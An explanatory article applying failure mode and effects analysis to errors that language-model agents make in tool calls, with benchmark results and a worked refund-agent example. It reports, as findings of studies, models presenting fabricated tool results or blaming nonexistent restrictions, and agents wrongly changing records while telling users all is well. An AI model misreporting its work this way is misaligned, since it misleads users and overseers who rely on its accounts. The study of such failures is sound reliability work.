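# Failure mode and effects analysis for LLM tool-use errors: ranking error patterns by severity and detectability

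## How FMEA works and what a tool call is

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a reliability engineering method for deciding which of a system's possible failures to deal with first. A team goes through the system part by part, or function by function, and lists each way it could fail and what would happen as a result. Engineers first used FMEA on military equipment, aircraft and spacecraft, and car makers, food producers and hospitals adopted it later. People who build and test software around large language models (LLMs) have begun to use it to analyze the mistakes a model makes when its output triggers another program.

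On its own a language model produces text and nothing else. For it to act, a developer connects it to tools: ordinary functions in other software, each with a name, a description and a list of the inputs, or arguments, that it takes. When the model produces a request in the right format, the program around the model runs the function and hands the result back as more text. Such a request is a tool call, and a system that works through a task by a series of such calls is an agent. Suppose a customer of an online shop reports that one of two lamps in order 48213 arrived broken. The lamp cost $40 and the whole order $95. The correct call looks like this:

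```
issue_refund(order_id="48213", amount=40.00)
```

A refund call may name a function that does not exist, omit the order number, or give the amount as a word. Schema validation, an automatic check of the call's format, names and argument types, catches all three errors. It does not catch a refund of $95.00 when the correct amount is $40.00, because both are valid numbers, or a correct refund that the agent sends twice.

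Evaluations of tool use often report a success rate, the share of attempted tasks that the agent completed correctly. Some report the share of correct calls instead, which is usually higher for the same agent because one wrong call can spoil a task that takes many. An agent that handles 950 of 1,000 refund requests correctly has a success rate of 95%. The rate is the same whether the payment program rejected the agent's calls on the other 50 requests and a clerk took over, or the agent sent 50 payments to the wrong people. Counting errors by kind partly distinguishes these cases. In an FMEA, analysts also judge how much harm each kind of error does and how likely the existing checks are to miss it.

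### Where the method came from

Accounts of when FMEA began differ by more than a decade. *75 Years of FMEAs* (Barsalou, 2024) found that authors disagree on both the year and the originating organisation, and dated the method to 1949. On 9 November of that year, the US military issued MIL-P-1629, a procedure for this kind of analysis. Other accounts credit reliability engineers of the late 1950s. *The Evolution and Practical Applications of Failure Modes and Effects Analyses* (Dussault, 1983), a survey for the US Air Force, traced the techniques from the 1950s. The foreword to *Recommended Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA) Practices for Non-Automobile Applications* (2001), from the vehicle and aerospace engineering society SAE, puts the first formal methods in the early 1960s. *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993), a guide from the Reliability Analysis Center,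 a Defense Department information centre, names NASA as the originator, but NASA was founded in 1958, nine years after the military issued its procedure.

The best date for the written procedure is 1949, because a dated document supports it. The later dates probably mark when the practice became common in aerospace.

The method then spread. SAE's *Design Analysis Procedure for Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1967) gave civil aerospace its own twelve-page procedure. A naval standard followed in 1974. Most later guides draw on the Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980). Ford's 1988 manual applied the analysis to manufacturing processes as well as product design, and according to SAE it grew into an industry-wide car standard in 1994. The Department of Defense cancelled its own standard in 1998, during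 a general move towards commercial ones.

The longer name, FMECA, comes from a second step. In the first, which is FMEA proper, the analyst lists the failure modes, follows their effects and puts each into one of four severity categories, from catastrophic (death or loss of the weapon system) down to minor (unscheduled repair). The second step, criticality analysis, ranks the modes by severity and probability together. Where failure data exist, the analyst calculates a criticality number for each mode:

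*C* = *β* × *α* × *λ* × *t*

Here *λ* is the part's failure rate, *α* the share of its failures that take this form, *t* the operating time, and *β* the probability that such a failure leads to the effect being analyzed. The Reliability Analysis Center gives the example of a resistor that fails 0.5 times per million hours, with open circuits making up three quarters of those failures. If an open circuit always has a catastrophic effect, the catastrophic criticality for one hour is 0.375 per million. If only one in ten open circuits has a catastrophic effect and the rest have a minor one, the catastrophic criticality is 0.0375 per million and the minor criticality is 0.3375 per million.

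Where no failure data exist, the analyst picks one of five levels, from "frequent" to "extremely unlikely", by judgement.

Neither step includes a number for detection. Under the 1980 standard, the analyst describes in words how an operator would notice the failure. The 1-to-10 scores that people now associate with FMEA belong to the version for manufacturing processes. The Reliability Analysis Center still described that version as new in 1993 and borrowed a form for it from a 1991 training presentation. Much of the later discussion of rankings concerns this newer, simpler version.

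### The worksheet

An analyst fills in the worksheet from left to right, starting with the function, which is what the part is for. The Department of Defense allowed analysts to divide a system either by the physical items in its drawings or by its functions. The functional method treats each function as an output that can go wrong, and engineers use it when they cannot identify the individual items. A tool call needs this method because nobody can point to the component of a language model that produces refund requests. An analyst can still define the function as "return the amount owed, once, on the right order" and ask how it might fail.

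The next item is the failure mode, the specific way in which the function fails, as an observer would see it. People most often confuse it with the cause. In the Reliability Analysis Center's example of a transistor, the open circuit is the failure mode, and the cracked chip inside is the mechanism behind it. For the refund, "amount too high" is the mode, and one possible cause is that the model used the order total instead of the item price. ASQ, the American Society for Quality, tells teams to brainstorm the modes and to rewrite the function in more detail if the modes do not show a loss of that function.

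The 1980 standard also supplies a checklist for this column, and it carries over surprisingly well to software. Premature operation is a refund issued before the customer has agreed to it. Failure to operate on time is a refund that never goes out, failure to stop is a second payment for the same order, and degraded output is a refund for the wrong amount.

The effect column covers the local effect on the item itself, the effect one level up, and the end effect on the whole system. The next columns list the failure mode's causes (there may be several), the checks already in place, the three scores, and the action the team recommends. After the action is carried out, the team scores the row again.

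The two rows below are printed as columns to make them easier to read. One is for the relief valve on a compressed-air tank, and the other is for the lamp refund. The scores are invented.

| Column | Relief valve | Refund call |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Open when tank pressure passes the limit | Return the amount owed, once, on the right order |
| Failure mode | Does not open | Amount too high |
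| Local effect | Air stays in the tank | Payment program accepts $95 |
| Next level | Pressure keeps rising if the compressor's cut-off switch has also failed | Customer receives $55 too much |
| End effect | Tank bursts; possible death | Shop loses money; its accounts are wrong |
| Cause | Corrosion holds the valve shut | Model uses the order total in place of the item price |
| Existing checks | Yearly test | Schema validation; monthly comparison of accounts |
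| Severity | 10 | 6 |
| Occurrence | 2 | 4 |
| Detection | 7 | 8 |
| Product | 140 | 192 |
| Action | Test the valve every month | Compare the amount with the item price before payment |
| Scores afterwards | 10 × 2 × 3 = 60 | 6 × 4 × 2 = 48 |

Schema validation doesn't improve the refund row's detection score, because the faulty call is correctly formatted. The monthly comparison of accounts helps little, since it finds the error after the money has gone. The new price check lowers the detection score from 8 to 2. The occurrence and severity scores stay the same, because the model will produce the wrong amount as often as before and an overpayment that gets through will cost as much. To lower the occurrence score, the team would have to change something upstream, such as the tool's description, and then measure again.

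The last two columns matter more than their position on the form suggests. In the foreword to its standard, the Department of Defense wrote that probably the greatest criticism of the method was its limited use in improving designs, and it blamed analyses done too late or separately from the design work. In a survey three years later, Dussault repeated the complaint about lateness and also cited cost, the difficulty of getting accurate failure data, and uncertainty about how much detail to include.

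### The three scores and their product

The severity score rates how bad the effect is, from 1 (insignificant) to 10 (catastrophic). The occurrence score rates how often the failure or its cause arises, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 10 (inevitable). The detection score rates the existing checks, and it runs the opposite way from what its name suggests. On the scale that Quality Magazine prints, 1 means that the check is certain to detect the problem and 10 means that it is certain *not* to. **A high detection score means that the failure is hard to detect.**

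Even careful documents can lead analysts to reverse the detection scale. The Reliability Analysis Center's instructions for its form tell the analyst to "estimate the probability of detecting a defect" on a scale from 1 to 10. An analyst who followed those words literally would give the highest numbers to the failures most likely to be detected, and so rank them too high.

The risk priority number (RPN) is the product of the three:

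RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

The risk priority number (RPN) runs from 1 to 1,000, and the team addresses the rows with the highest values first. The Reliability Analysis Center sets a condition for each score so that a single check isn't counted twice. The analyst scores occurrence as if nobody caught the error before it reached the customer, detection assuming the cause has already arisen, and severity assuming the failure has happened. Under those conditions, the RPN resembles an expected loss, which is the chance of an error times the chance that the checks miss it times the harm. The resemblance is only approximate because the scores are positions on a scale, and multiplying them treats an 8 as twice a 4. This weakness matters in the worked ranking of refund errors.

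Two more of the Center's rules apply directly to agents. The first is that random spot checks do not improve a detection score, because they are unlikely to find an isolated defect, but statistical sampling does. A supervisor who reads a few conversations at random therefore does not improve the refund row's detection score. The second rule lets the analyst choose the frequency that each occurrence number represents, provided that it stays the same throughout one analysis. The refund's 192 and the valve's 140 come from different worksheets with different scales, so they cannot be compared to judge which failure is more serious.

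The Department of Defense defined severity by the worst potential consequence of a failure, which for a tool call depends on where the tool is used. A score of 6 for an excessive refund is reasonable if a shop's orders rarely exceed a few hundred dollars, but the same error pattern at a jeweller's would need a higher score, even with the same model and tool.

### What the ranking takes for granted

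The quality of a ranked worksheet depends on four assumptions. Each comes partly from the method's standards and partly from common practice.

A ranking can only include the failure modes that somebody has written down, so practitioners who habitually treat the top of the list as the greatest risks are assuming that the list is nearly complete. The 1980 standard does require analysts to list all predictable failure modes at each level of the system, but they may miss some even in simple hardware. For example, the Reliability Analysis Center's catalogue of typical failures gives a relief valve two modes, premature opening (77%) and leaking (23%). These shares add up to 100%, yet the catalogue omits the mode in the table above, a valve that does not open when it should. The method's own authorities were more cautious about software. The Department of Defense excluded it from its standard, and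 Dussault reported that systems mixing hardware and software had resisted the conventional techniques because they have so many possible configurations.

FMEA analyses failure modes one at a time. The Department of Defense instructed analysts to treat each failure as the only one in the system, and the Reliability Analysis Center explained that nobody has the time or money to work through every combination. For combinations, it recommended fault tree analysis, which starts from an unwanted event and works backwards to the sets of failures that could produce it. But the 1980 standard makes an exception that is relevant to agents. If a failure is undetectable, the analyst must also consider the effect of a second failure. The same applies to safety devices, which is why the valve's row mentions the cut-off switch. The later process form has no column for a second failure, so a team that works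 from the form alone can easily miss the exception. The team can also start to believe that failures occur independently, when the method analyses them separately only for convenience. Later sections test whether they are independent.

An occurrence score also assumes that the failure rate is steady under stated conditions. In the original method, the Department of Defense preferred data from tests on the specific equipment under "identical conditions of use", corrected handbook rates for the operating environment, and gave the worksheet a column for the phase of the mission in which the failure occurs. The process form has no such column, so people commonly record a score, say a 4, without noting which model, instructions and set of tools it describes. That may do little harm for a valve, since next year's valve will be much like today's, but a developer can change an agent's instructions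 in an afternoon, and the old score may then no longer apply.

Lastly, the analyst must be able to trace each effect from the item to the level above it and on to the whole system. The method requires block diagrams of the system for this purpose. For the compressor, the diagram is enough, because air that cannot leave the tank raises the pressure, and the path from there to the burst follows from physics. For the refund, the diagram only goes as far as the payment program. The result of the call then goes back to the model as text, and the next step depends on what the model produces from it. The model may tell the customer that $95 is on its way, close the case, or use the wrong figure in another call.

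## ToolScan and later benchmarks that report error patterns

To fill in a worksheet for an agent, an analyst needs a list of the ways tool calls go wrong and a rough estimate of how often each happens. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks given to many models under the same conditions, can supply part of both. In 2024 most tool-use benchmarks gave only a success rate, according to *TOOLSCAN* (Kokane, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a benchmark that was designed to count errors by kind as well. The team built it at Salesforce, first called it SpecTool, and presented it under its present name in 2025 at a workshop on trust in language models.

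ToolScan has 150 queries in ten environments, each a set of related functions, such as those for searching patents or films. The team took seed queries from two older benchmarks and had GPT-4 make them harder by adding constraints, rewording them or mixing in irrelevant details. From the resulting 600 queries, they removed those that the functions could not answer, reviewed the rest by hand and kept about 150. Human annotators then recorded the different sequences of calls that would answer each query. The queries are spread unevenly, with half in films, spaceflight news and patents, and five in travel.

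The model works through a query one call at a time. A built-in check looks at each call's format, function name, argument names and argument types. If it finds a fault, it returns an error message that lists the valid options, and the model can try again. Otherwise the function runs and the model receives the result.

### Seven error patterns

| Error pattern | Example | Does the built-in check look for it? |
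|---|---|---|
| Invalid format: the output does not follow the required layout | The model names a function but leaves out the "Action Input" part | Yes |
| Incorrect function name: the model invents a function | The model calls `get_patent_with_author`, which is not on the list | Yes |
| Incorrect argument name: the model invents an argument | For horror films from 1970 to 2020, a Llama model wrote `releasestart` instead of `startyear` | Yes |
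| Incorrect argument type: the value is the wrong kind of data | xLAM gave the text "True" instead of the logical value True when checking a web domain | Yes |
| Incorrect argument value: the value is wrong, or a required argument is missing | Asked for jokes about food, GPT-3.5 requested jokes about the workplace | No |
| Insufficient calls: the model makes too few calls to answer the whole query | Asked about the film *Endgame* and where to stream it, GPT-4 looked up the film only | No |
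| Repeated calls: the model makes exactly the same call again | Small models called the same function in a loop even though it kept failing | No |

The first two examples are illustrations based on ToolScan's prompt and function names. The other five come from the models that Kokane and colleagues tested.

The built-in check does much the same job as schema validation, so the first four patterns would rarely get through in a well-built product. Wrong values, insufficient calls and repeated calls would still get through. The category of incorrect values needs splitting because it also includes missing required arguments, which schema validation catches. Otherwise, an analyst using ToolScan's seven patterns would have to give a missing order number and a wrong amount the same detection score.

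Insufficient calls also have more than one cause. Kokane and colleagues found that GPT models often answered the first part of a query and then stopped, while other models confused functions with similar names and ignored one of the constraints. Both would appear in the worksheet as causes, and they need different repairs.

### How ToolScan calculates its scores

For each error pattern, a model's score is the average over all queries of

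1 − *e* / *N*

Here *e* is the number of calls with that error in one query, and *N* is the maximum number of steps allowed. A higher score is better, and 1.00 means the error never occurred. The published formula is a sum, but the published scores lie between 0 and 1, so the team must have divided by the number of queries. For incorrect values and insufficient calls, the error count depends on which route the model was taking to the answer, so the team compares the model's calls with every route the annotators recorded and keeps the lowest count.

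Kokane and colleagues describe the scores as percentages of calls without the error, but the formula divides the number of errors by the number of steps the model was allowed. A model usually takes fewer steps than that, so a score of 0.94 usually means an error rate above 6%. Suppose the limit is 15 steps. One model makes 5 calls and gets 3 values wrong, and another makes 15 calls and also gets 3 wrong. Both score 0.80, although the first was wrong in 60% of its calls and the second in 20%. A model that stops early also has fewer chances to invent a function name, which raises its score on that pattern.

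One minus the score is therefore only a rough guide to the error rate. It can help show which of two models makes an error more often if they make similar numbers of calls. An occurrence score needs a rate per call or per task, so an analyst would have to recount the errors from the logs.

### Similar success rates, different errors

The team tested 13 models, all of them now old. These are the results for five:

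| Score | GPT-4 | xLAM-8x7B | GPT-4o | Code-Llama-13B | Mixtral-8x22B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Insufficient calls | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Repeated calls | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Format | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Function name | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Argument name | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
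| Argument type | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Argument value | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

GPT-4, GPT-4o and xLAM-8x7B, which Salesforce tuned for tool calls, have success rates between 0.70 and 0.73, a gap of four or five queries out of 150 that could easily be chance. Their scores for insufficient calls differ much more, at 0.84, 0.79 and 0.59. Going by the table, a developer using GPT-4o should first check that the agent has dealt with every part of a request. Code-Llama-13B and Mixtral-8x22B also have nearly equal success rates, but Code-Llama often got the format wrong. Mixtral almost never did, and was weakest on argument types and values.

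GPT-4o's score of 0.59 is hard to reconcile with its 70% success rate, though. If every query with a missing call counted as a failure, at most 30% of its queries could have had one. Its score could then not fall below 0.70 unless the missing calls in some queries outnumbered the permitted steps. Either GPT-4o often succeeded without calls that the annotators thought necessary, or the team did not calculate the score exactly as they defined it. If the first explanation is right, some of these "errors" did no harm. The difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4 is probably real, but its size is doubtful.

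Elsewhere in the table, the results are in line with what the models' training would suggest. Models tuned for tool calls rarely invented names, while Vicuna-13B, a chat model, scored 0.40 on argument names and 0.50 on function names. Kokane and colleagues also ran four experiments on how irrelevant details, feedback, output format and similar tool names change the scores. They noticed that repeated calls tend to occur alongside insufficient calls.

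### What the counts leave out

ToolScan does not measure harm. Most of its functions look things up, so a wrong value usually gives the user the wrong joke or an incomplete list of films. An analyst can take the names of error patterns from the benchmark, but not severity scores, which depend on where the tool is used.

The counts also don't show whether anyone would notice the error. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, sorted the output of 18 models on another benchmark into correct calls and six kinds of error. They point out that ordinary code can catch some of these errors, and that developers can prevent some by restricting what the model can write. Wrong values of the right type and unnecessary calls are difficult to catch in these ways, so the team trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on each model's internal activity at the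 end of a tool call. For most of the models analyzed, the probe gives a random incorrect call a higher error score than a random correct one more than 80% of the time. The probe is useful, but it would still produce many false alarms in an agent whose calls are nearly all correct. The test calls were also short and clean, and a probe needs access to the model's internals, which customers of closed models do not have.

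How often an error occurs can depend on whether the system signals a fault. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) made Gemini 2.5 Flash call a tool and then returned an unusable result. They counted an answer as dishonest if the model presented an unsupported value without a warning or blamed a restriction that did not exist. When the result carried an error status, the model gave no dishonest answers under a prompt typical of deployed products. When the result carried the status "ok" but the value was blacked out, 45.3% of answers were dishonest.

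The overall rate of dishonest answers was 14.1%, but this may be a poor basis for a company's occurrence score because it averages over eight kinds of tool failure that Sethi and colleagues made equally common. If nearly all of a company's tool failures are timeouts, its rate should be close to zero, and if most are blacked-out values, it could be above 40%. Sethi and colleagues added one sentence that made the model write whether retrieval had succeeded before it answered, and dishonest answers fell to 0.87%. Ordinary software can also read the resulting flag, so the change improves both the occurrence score and the detection score.

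### The picture in 2026

Newer benchmarks still find many errors, but fewer are format errors. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents WildToolBench, which is meant to imitate how people really talk to an assistant. Users in the team's logs combined several requests in one message, left out details they had mentioned earlier, and switched between tasks and small talk. The team wrote 256 dialogues with four tasks each (1,024 tasks in total) and checked the correct tool calls by hand. They tested 57 models, including GPT-5, and none completed all four tasks in more than 15% of the dialogues.

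The error table sorts each model's failed tasks into nine kinds. Yu and colleagues contrast a "cautious" profile with an "eager" one. Gemini-2.0-Thinking, their cautious example, failed 399 tasks, including 98 where it refused to act and 32 where the error was a wrong tool or missing information. Grok-4, the eager example, failed 511 tasks, including 19 refusals and 123 errors involving a wrong tool or missing information. It also failed 34% of the tasks that needed no tool, compared with 5% for Gemini.

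These profiles matter for an FMEA because the two kinds of error have different effects. If the agent refuses a refund request, the customer will probably complain, and a clerk can then make the payment. If the agent calls the wrong tool, it may change a record that nobody looks at for weeks. Grok-4's errors would therefore probably deserve higher severity and detection scores than Gemini's in most shops, and they are also more frequent.

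Wrong argument types made up only 1% to 4% of the errors of the leading models in the table. Yu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty has moved from syntax to meaning and logic, and that errors in arguments are now the smaller problem. They are right about the shift, but their claim about arguments is truer of types than of values. Wrong values caused 12% of Gemini-2.0-Thinking's failures, more than wrong tools and missing information did.

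*EmailBench*, a Microsoft benchmark by Singh, Uniyal and colleagues (2026), tested eight model configurations on 206 tasks involving email, calendars and contacts. The best of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, made 1,170 calls, and 99.7% ran without an observed failure, but it passed only 33.5% of the tasks. A developer who watched only the error log would have missed most of the failed tasks.

Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, looked at what a model does with a result after the tool has returned it. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them the model needs a tool, and the tool returns a value that differs from what the model is likely to remember, such as an unexpected share price. An answer with the remembered value then shows that the model did not use the result. The other 250 are control tasks, which the model should answer without a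 tool. Soni counted four kinds of failure:

- a skipped tool, where the model never makes the call it needs
- an ignored result, where it makes the call but does not use what comes back
- a fabricated output, where it adds invented details to the result
- an unnecessary call, where it uses a tool on a control task

The best of 19 models, Grok-4.3, used its tools correctly in 86.3% of the tasks that needed them. Qwen3.6-27B (79.3%) and GPT-5.4-Mini (79.1%) were nearly tied. Nearly all of Qwen's failures were skipped tools. GPT-5.4-Mini skipped fewer, but it ignored the tool's result in 5.5% of tasks, compared with 0.7% for Qwen. A skipped tool is easy to find because the log contains no call, but to find an ignored result, somebody has to compare the log with the answer, since both look normal. Qwen3.6-27B would therefore be the better choice of the two for a team that mainly worries about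 undetected errors.

Soni's main example compares two models of similar size. Llama-3.1-70B called a tool on 78% of the control tasks and got only 9% of them right, while Qwen2.5-72B got 98% right. Soni argues that overall scores hide such differences, but in this case that is partly because the benchmark's main score leaves out the control tasks. Llama-3.1-70B and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B are close on that score, at 62.6% and 65.3%. Across all 1,000 tasks, Llama gets about 49% right and Qwen2.5-7B about 73%, so a plain success rate would have revealed the problem, though not its cause.

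### Which patterns recur

Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, compared 27 papers covering 19 benchmarks. They collected more than sixty named error categories and grouped them into six clusters, including one for tool calls. The recurring tool-call errors are wrong or invented function names, missing or invented arguments, and needlessly repeated calls. When a user leaves out a necessary detail, models tend to make up a plausible value instead of asking. They also found that models have steadily improved at choosing and filling in a single call, but that tasks over several turns remain much harder.

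This is good support for putting those errors in a first draft of a worksheet, but weaker support for any ranking of them, because the list of patterns has stayed stable longer than their order. Albayaydh and colleagues conclude that tool-call errors are concentrated in function names and arguments, more than in understanding the task. Yu and colleagues found nearly the reverse in their larger and more recent set of models, and even in ToolScan the most common pattern was insufficient calls. The review by Albayaydh and colleagues covers papers from 2023 onwards and did not rerun any of their experiments, so its conclusion may describe older models better than current ones.

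### The case for a single success rate

Evaluations should still report a success rate alongside errors by kind. Error categories differ so much between benchmarks that their counts are rarely comparable. ToolScan, for example, counts a missing required argument as an incorrect value, while Yeats and colleagues give it its own category. Success rates from different benchmarks aren't comparable either, because the tasks differ, but within one benchmark every model is scored on the same tasks.

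The best example is Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 business tasks such as refunds, bookings and insurance claims. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) let the agent finish each task, then ran code that compared the company's records with what they should contain. An attempt can pass by any valid route, but it fails if any change is wrong, missing or extra. No one had to read each attempt, so the team could run every task 20 times per model. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts, but in all 20 attempts on only 47.5% of tasks. The repeated runs exposed this inconsistency, which makes an agent hard to rely on.

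Li and colleagues also labeled each failed attempt with its main fault, but developers can learn surprisingly little from these labels. "Tool usage", which covers agents that failed to recover from tool errors or unsuccessful lookups, accounts for 96.4% of Claude Opus 5's failures and 97.0% of GPT-6 Astra's. The two profiles are almost identical, yet GPT-6 Astra's success rate is eight points lower. The main protection a success rate offers is that nobody can improve it by renaming failures. Splitting "tool usage" into five labels, for example, would completely change the profiles without affecting the success rates.

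Counts of error patterns are useful only if the check behind them is reliable, and in some benchmarks it isn't. In ToolFailBench, the models average 71% correct tool use under a fixed set of rules and 75% under a majority vote of those rules and two language models. Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4-Mini nearly tie under the vote but differ by more than four points under the rules alone. The raters also agreed less about ignored results than about skipped tools, so ignored results are harder to count as well as harder to notice in use. EmailBench, too, relies partly on a language model as judge. Singh and colleagues separated out 54 tasks for which the agents appeared to lack the necessary tools or data, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 48% of those but only 28% of the rest. Lenient grading probably explains some of that gap, since the 54 tasks depended more often on the judge alone, though the two groups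 also differ in other ways.

Even a reliable success rate counts every failure equally. In Thinkingbox, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have nearly the same success rate, at 66.5% and 65.4%. The label closest to an excessive refund is "wrong state update", where the agent successfully changes a record but the result is wrong, sometimes while telling the user that all is well. This was the main fault in 2.0% of Claude Opus 5's failures and 8.3% of GPT-5.4's, or about 0.7% and 2.9% of all attempts. The true figures may be higher, because each failure has only one label. At these rates, a shop handling 10,000 similar requests would get about 70 wrong changes with Claude Opus 5 and 290 with GPT-5.4.

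## A worked ranking for an agent that issues refunds

An analyst could build an FMEA from ToolScan's error counts for a customer-service agent at an online jeweller, where a refund can be several thousand dollars. The agent can look up orders and call `issue_refund`, and every call goes through schema validation before it runs.

The error rates serve only as sample data because they come from GPT-4's 2024 results, which mostly describe searches. They are also rough, since one minus a ToolScan score only approximates an error rate, as explained earlier. The severity and detection scores are illustrative, and a real team would base them on its own payment records and tests.

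An occurrence rate under 1% scores 2, 1–5% scores 4, 5–10% scores 6, and 10–20% scores 8. None of GPT-4's rates falls in the 1–5% band.

### The worksheet

| Error pattern | Rate | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | 6% | 9 | 6 | 8 | 432 |
| Insufficient calls | 16% | 5 | 8 | 6 | 240 |
| Repeated calls | 0% | 8 | 2 | 5 | 80 |
| Wrong type | 7% | 2 | 6 | 2 | 24 |
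| Wrong argument name | 6% | 2 | 6 | 1 | 12 |
| Wrong function name | 6% | 2 | 6 | 1 | 12 |
| Invalid format | 0% | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

A wrong value gets a severity score of 9 because the agent can send thousands of dollars to a stranger if it uses somebody else's order number. It gets an 8 for detection because the call passes validation and the jeweller compares its accounts only once a month. Insufficient calls are less severe. If a customer returns two rings and the agent refunds one, the jeweller can still pay the rest, and the customer will often complain. A repeated call pays the same refund twice. A clerk has a fair chance of noticing the two payments because they appear next to each other in the log, but only after the money has gone.

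The four patterns with the lowest detection scores are the ones that ToolScan's built-in check catches. When Kokane and colleagues switched off the check's feedback, models often repeated the same mistake, such as an invented function name, and completed fewer tasks. The low scores therefore apply only if the jeweller has an equivalent check.

Wrong types get a 2 for detection instead of a 1 because some software silently converts one type into another. The text "4.000", which means four thousand in Germany, could become a refund of 4. A team that took this seriously might raise the severity score from 2 to 9, which would bring the RPN to 108 and move wrong types ahead of repeated calls.

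Ranked by frequency alone, insufficient calls would come first and wrong types second. Wrong values would tie for third with the two kinds of wrong name, and repeated calls would tie for last with invalid formats. Ranking by RPN puts wrong values first and repeated calls third, and drops wrong types to fourth. This seems a better order for the jeweller to work in, since the software already rejects nearly all wrong types but none of the wrong order numbers.

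However, the improvement comes entirely from the severity and detection scores, which ToolScan cannot supply. Wrong values and wrong function names have the same rate, but these scores give them RPNs of 432 and 12. Wrong values would still rank first even if half of these errors were missing arguments, which validation catches, because the occurrence score would fall to 4 and the RPN to 288.

### The same errors in a film search

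Suppose that the same model, with the same error rates, now answers questions about films and can only read from a database. A wrong value might leave a few films off a list, and insufficient calls might leave half of a question unanswered. Both get a severity score of 3:

- wrong value: 3 × 6 × 8 = 144
- insufficient calls: 3 × 8 × 6 = 144

The two patterns now tie. Each pattern's occurrence and detection scores multiply to 48 in both worksheets, so wrong values ranked higher at the jeweller's only because of their severity score. A repeated search wastes about a second, so its severity score is 1 and its RPN falls from 80 to 10.

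A company that sells a model can therefore publish the model's error rates, but not a risk ranking of those errors that holds for every customer. The film service would have to choose between its two leading problems on other grounds, such as which is cheaper to fix.

### Adding a confirmation step

The jeweller now adds a confirmation step. Before a refund goes out, the software shows a clerk the order number, the customer's name, the price of the returned item, the amount in the call and any earlier refunds on the order. The payment runs only if the clerk approves it.

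| Error pattern | RPN before | Scores afterwards | RPN afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient calls | 240 | 5 × 8 × 6 | 240 |
| Wrong value | 432 | 9 × 6 × 3 | 162 |
| Repeated calls | 80 | 8 × 2 × 2 | 32 |

The other four rows stay the same because validation rejects those calls before the clerk sees them. Insufficient calls now rank first. Their score also stays the same, because the clerk has nothing to approve when the agent never makes the second refund call. To catch these errors, the jeweller would need a separate check that compares the customer's request with the completed refunds before the agent closes the case.

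The detection score of 3 is the least well-supported score in this table. If the agent gets about 94 refunds in 100 right, the clerk will spend most of the day approving correct ones and may stop reading them. The jeweller could test this by slipping wrong amounts into the queue and counting how many the clerk stops. If the clerk stopped only half, a score of 3 would be hard to justify, and a score of 6 would bring the RPN back up to 324.

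The scores also apply to only one configuration of the deployed agent's model, prompt, tool set, permissions and checks. The confirmation step changed only the checks, but that was enough to reorder the list.

### What goes wrong when the scores are multiplied

Engineers have criticised the RPN for decades. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) called the method "seriously flawed from a technical perspective" and named four problems: it uses ranks as if they were quantities, its scale has gaps, very different failures can get the same value, and small changes in a score have uneven effects.

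Wheeler (2011) explained the first problem in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*. The scores are ordinal, meaning they only rank failures, but multiplication needs a scale with equal steps and a true zero, such as weight or money.

In the jeweller's worksheet, the occurrence bands have the scores 2, 4, 6 and 8, but the scores 1, 2, 3 and 8 would put them in the same order. With the second set, wrong values score 9 × 3 × 8 = 216 and insufficient calls score 5 × 8 × 6 = 240, so the top two rows change places even though no error has become more or less frequent.

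The gaps arise because the 1,000 possible combinations of scores give only 120 different products, as Wheeler pointed out. Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi (2019), in *A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers*, noted that 88% of the range is empty and that the next value below 1,000 is 900. The gaps do little harm, since a ranking needs only an order, but the ties are more troublesome. Eighteen combinations produce the film search's 144, including a severity score of 9 with an occurrence score of 8 and a detection score of 2. In Wheeler's example from the car industry, a hazardous fault that affects one vehicle in three, with a moderately high chance of detection during design, has an RPN of 360. An equally common flaw in fit and finish that nobody can detect at that stage has the same RPN.

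A minor disagreement between two analysts can also change the RPN much more for some rows than for others. In the original worksheet, one more point of severity would add 48 to the RPN for wrong values and 2 for invalid formats.

The RPN can also rank a severe failure below a mild one. Suppose the jeweller adds two rows. In the first, the agent refunds a $5,000 ring to a thief's account. This is rare and a fraud check usually stops it, so it scores 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 3 for detection, giving an RPN of 54. In the second, the agent tells the customer the wrong date for when a refund will arrive. This is common but does little harm, so it scores 3, 6 and 4, giving an RPN of 72. The jeweller would therefore deal with wrong dates first. But before any checks, a $5,000 loss on 0.5% of requests costs about 70 times as much as a $5 loss on 7% of them, and the detection scores of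 3 and 4 are too close to make up for that.

Other ways of combining the scores treat the pair differently:

| Method | Refund to a thief (9, 2, 3) | Wrong date (3, 6, 4) | Which comes first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPN | 54 | 72 | Wrong date |
| Sum of the scores | 14 | 13 | Refund to a thief |
| Severity-first code | 923 | 364 | Refund to a thief |
| Action Priority | Low | Low | Neither |

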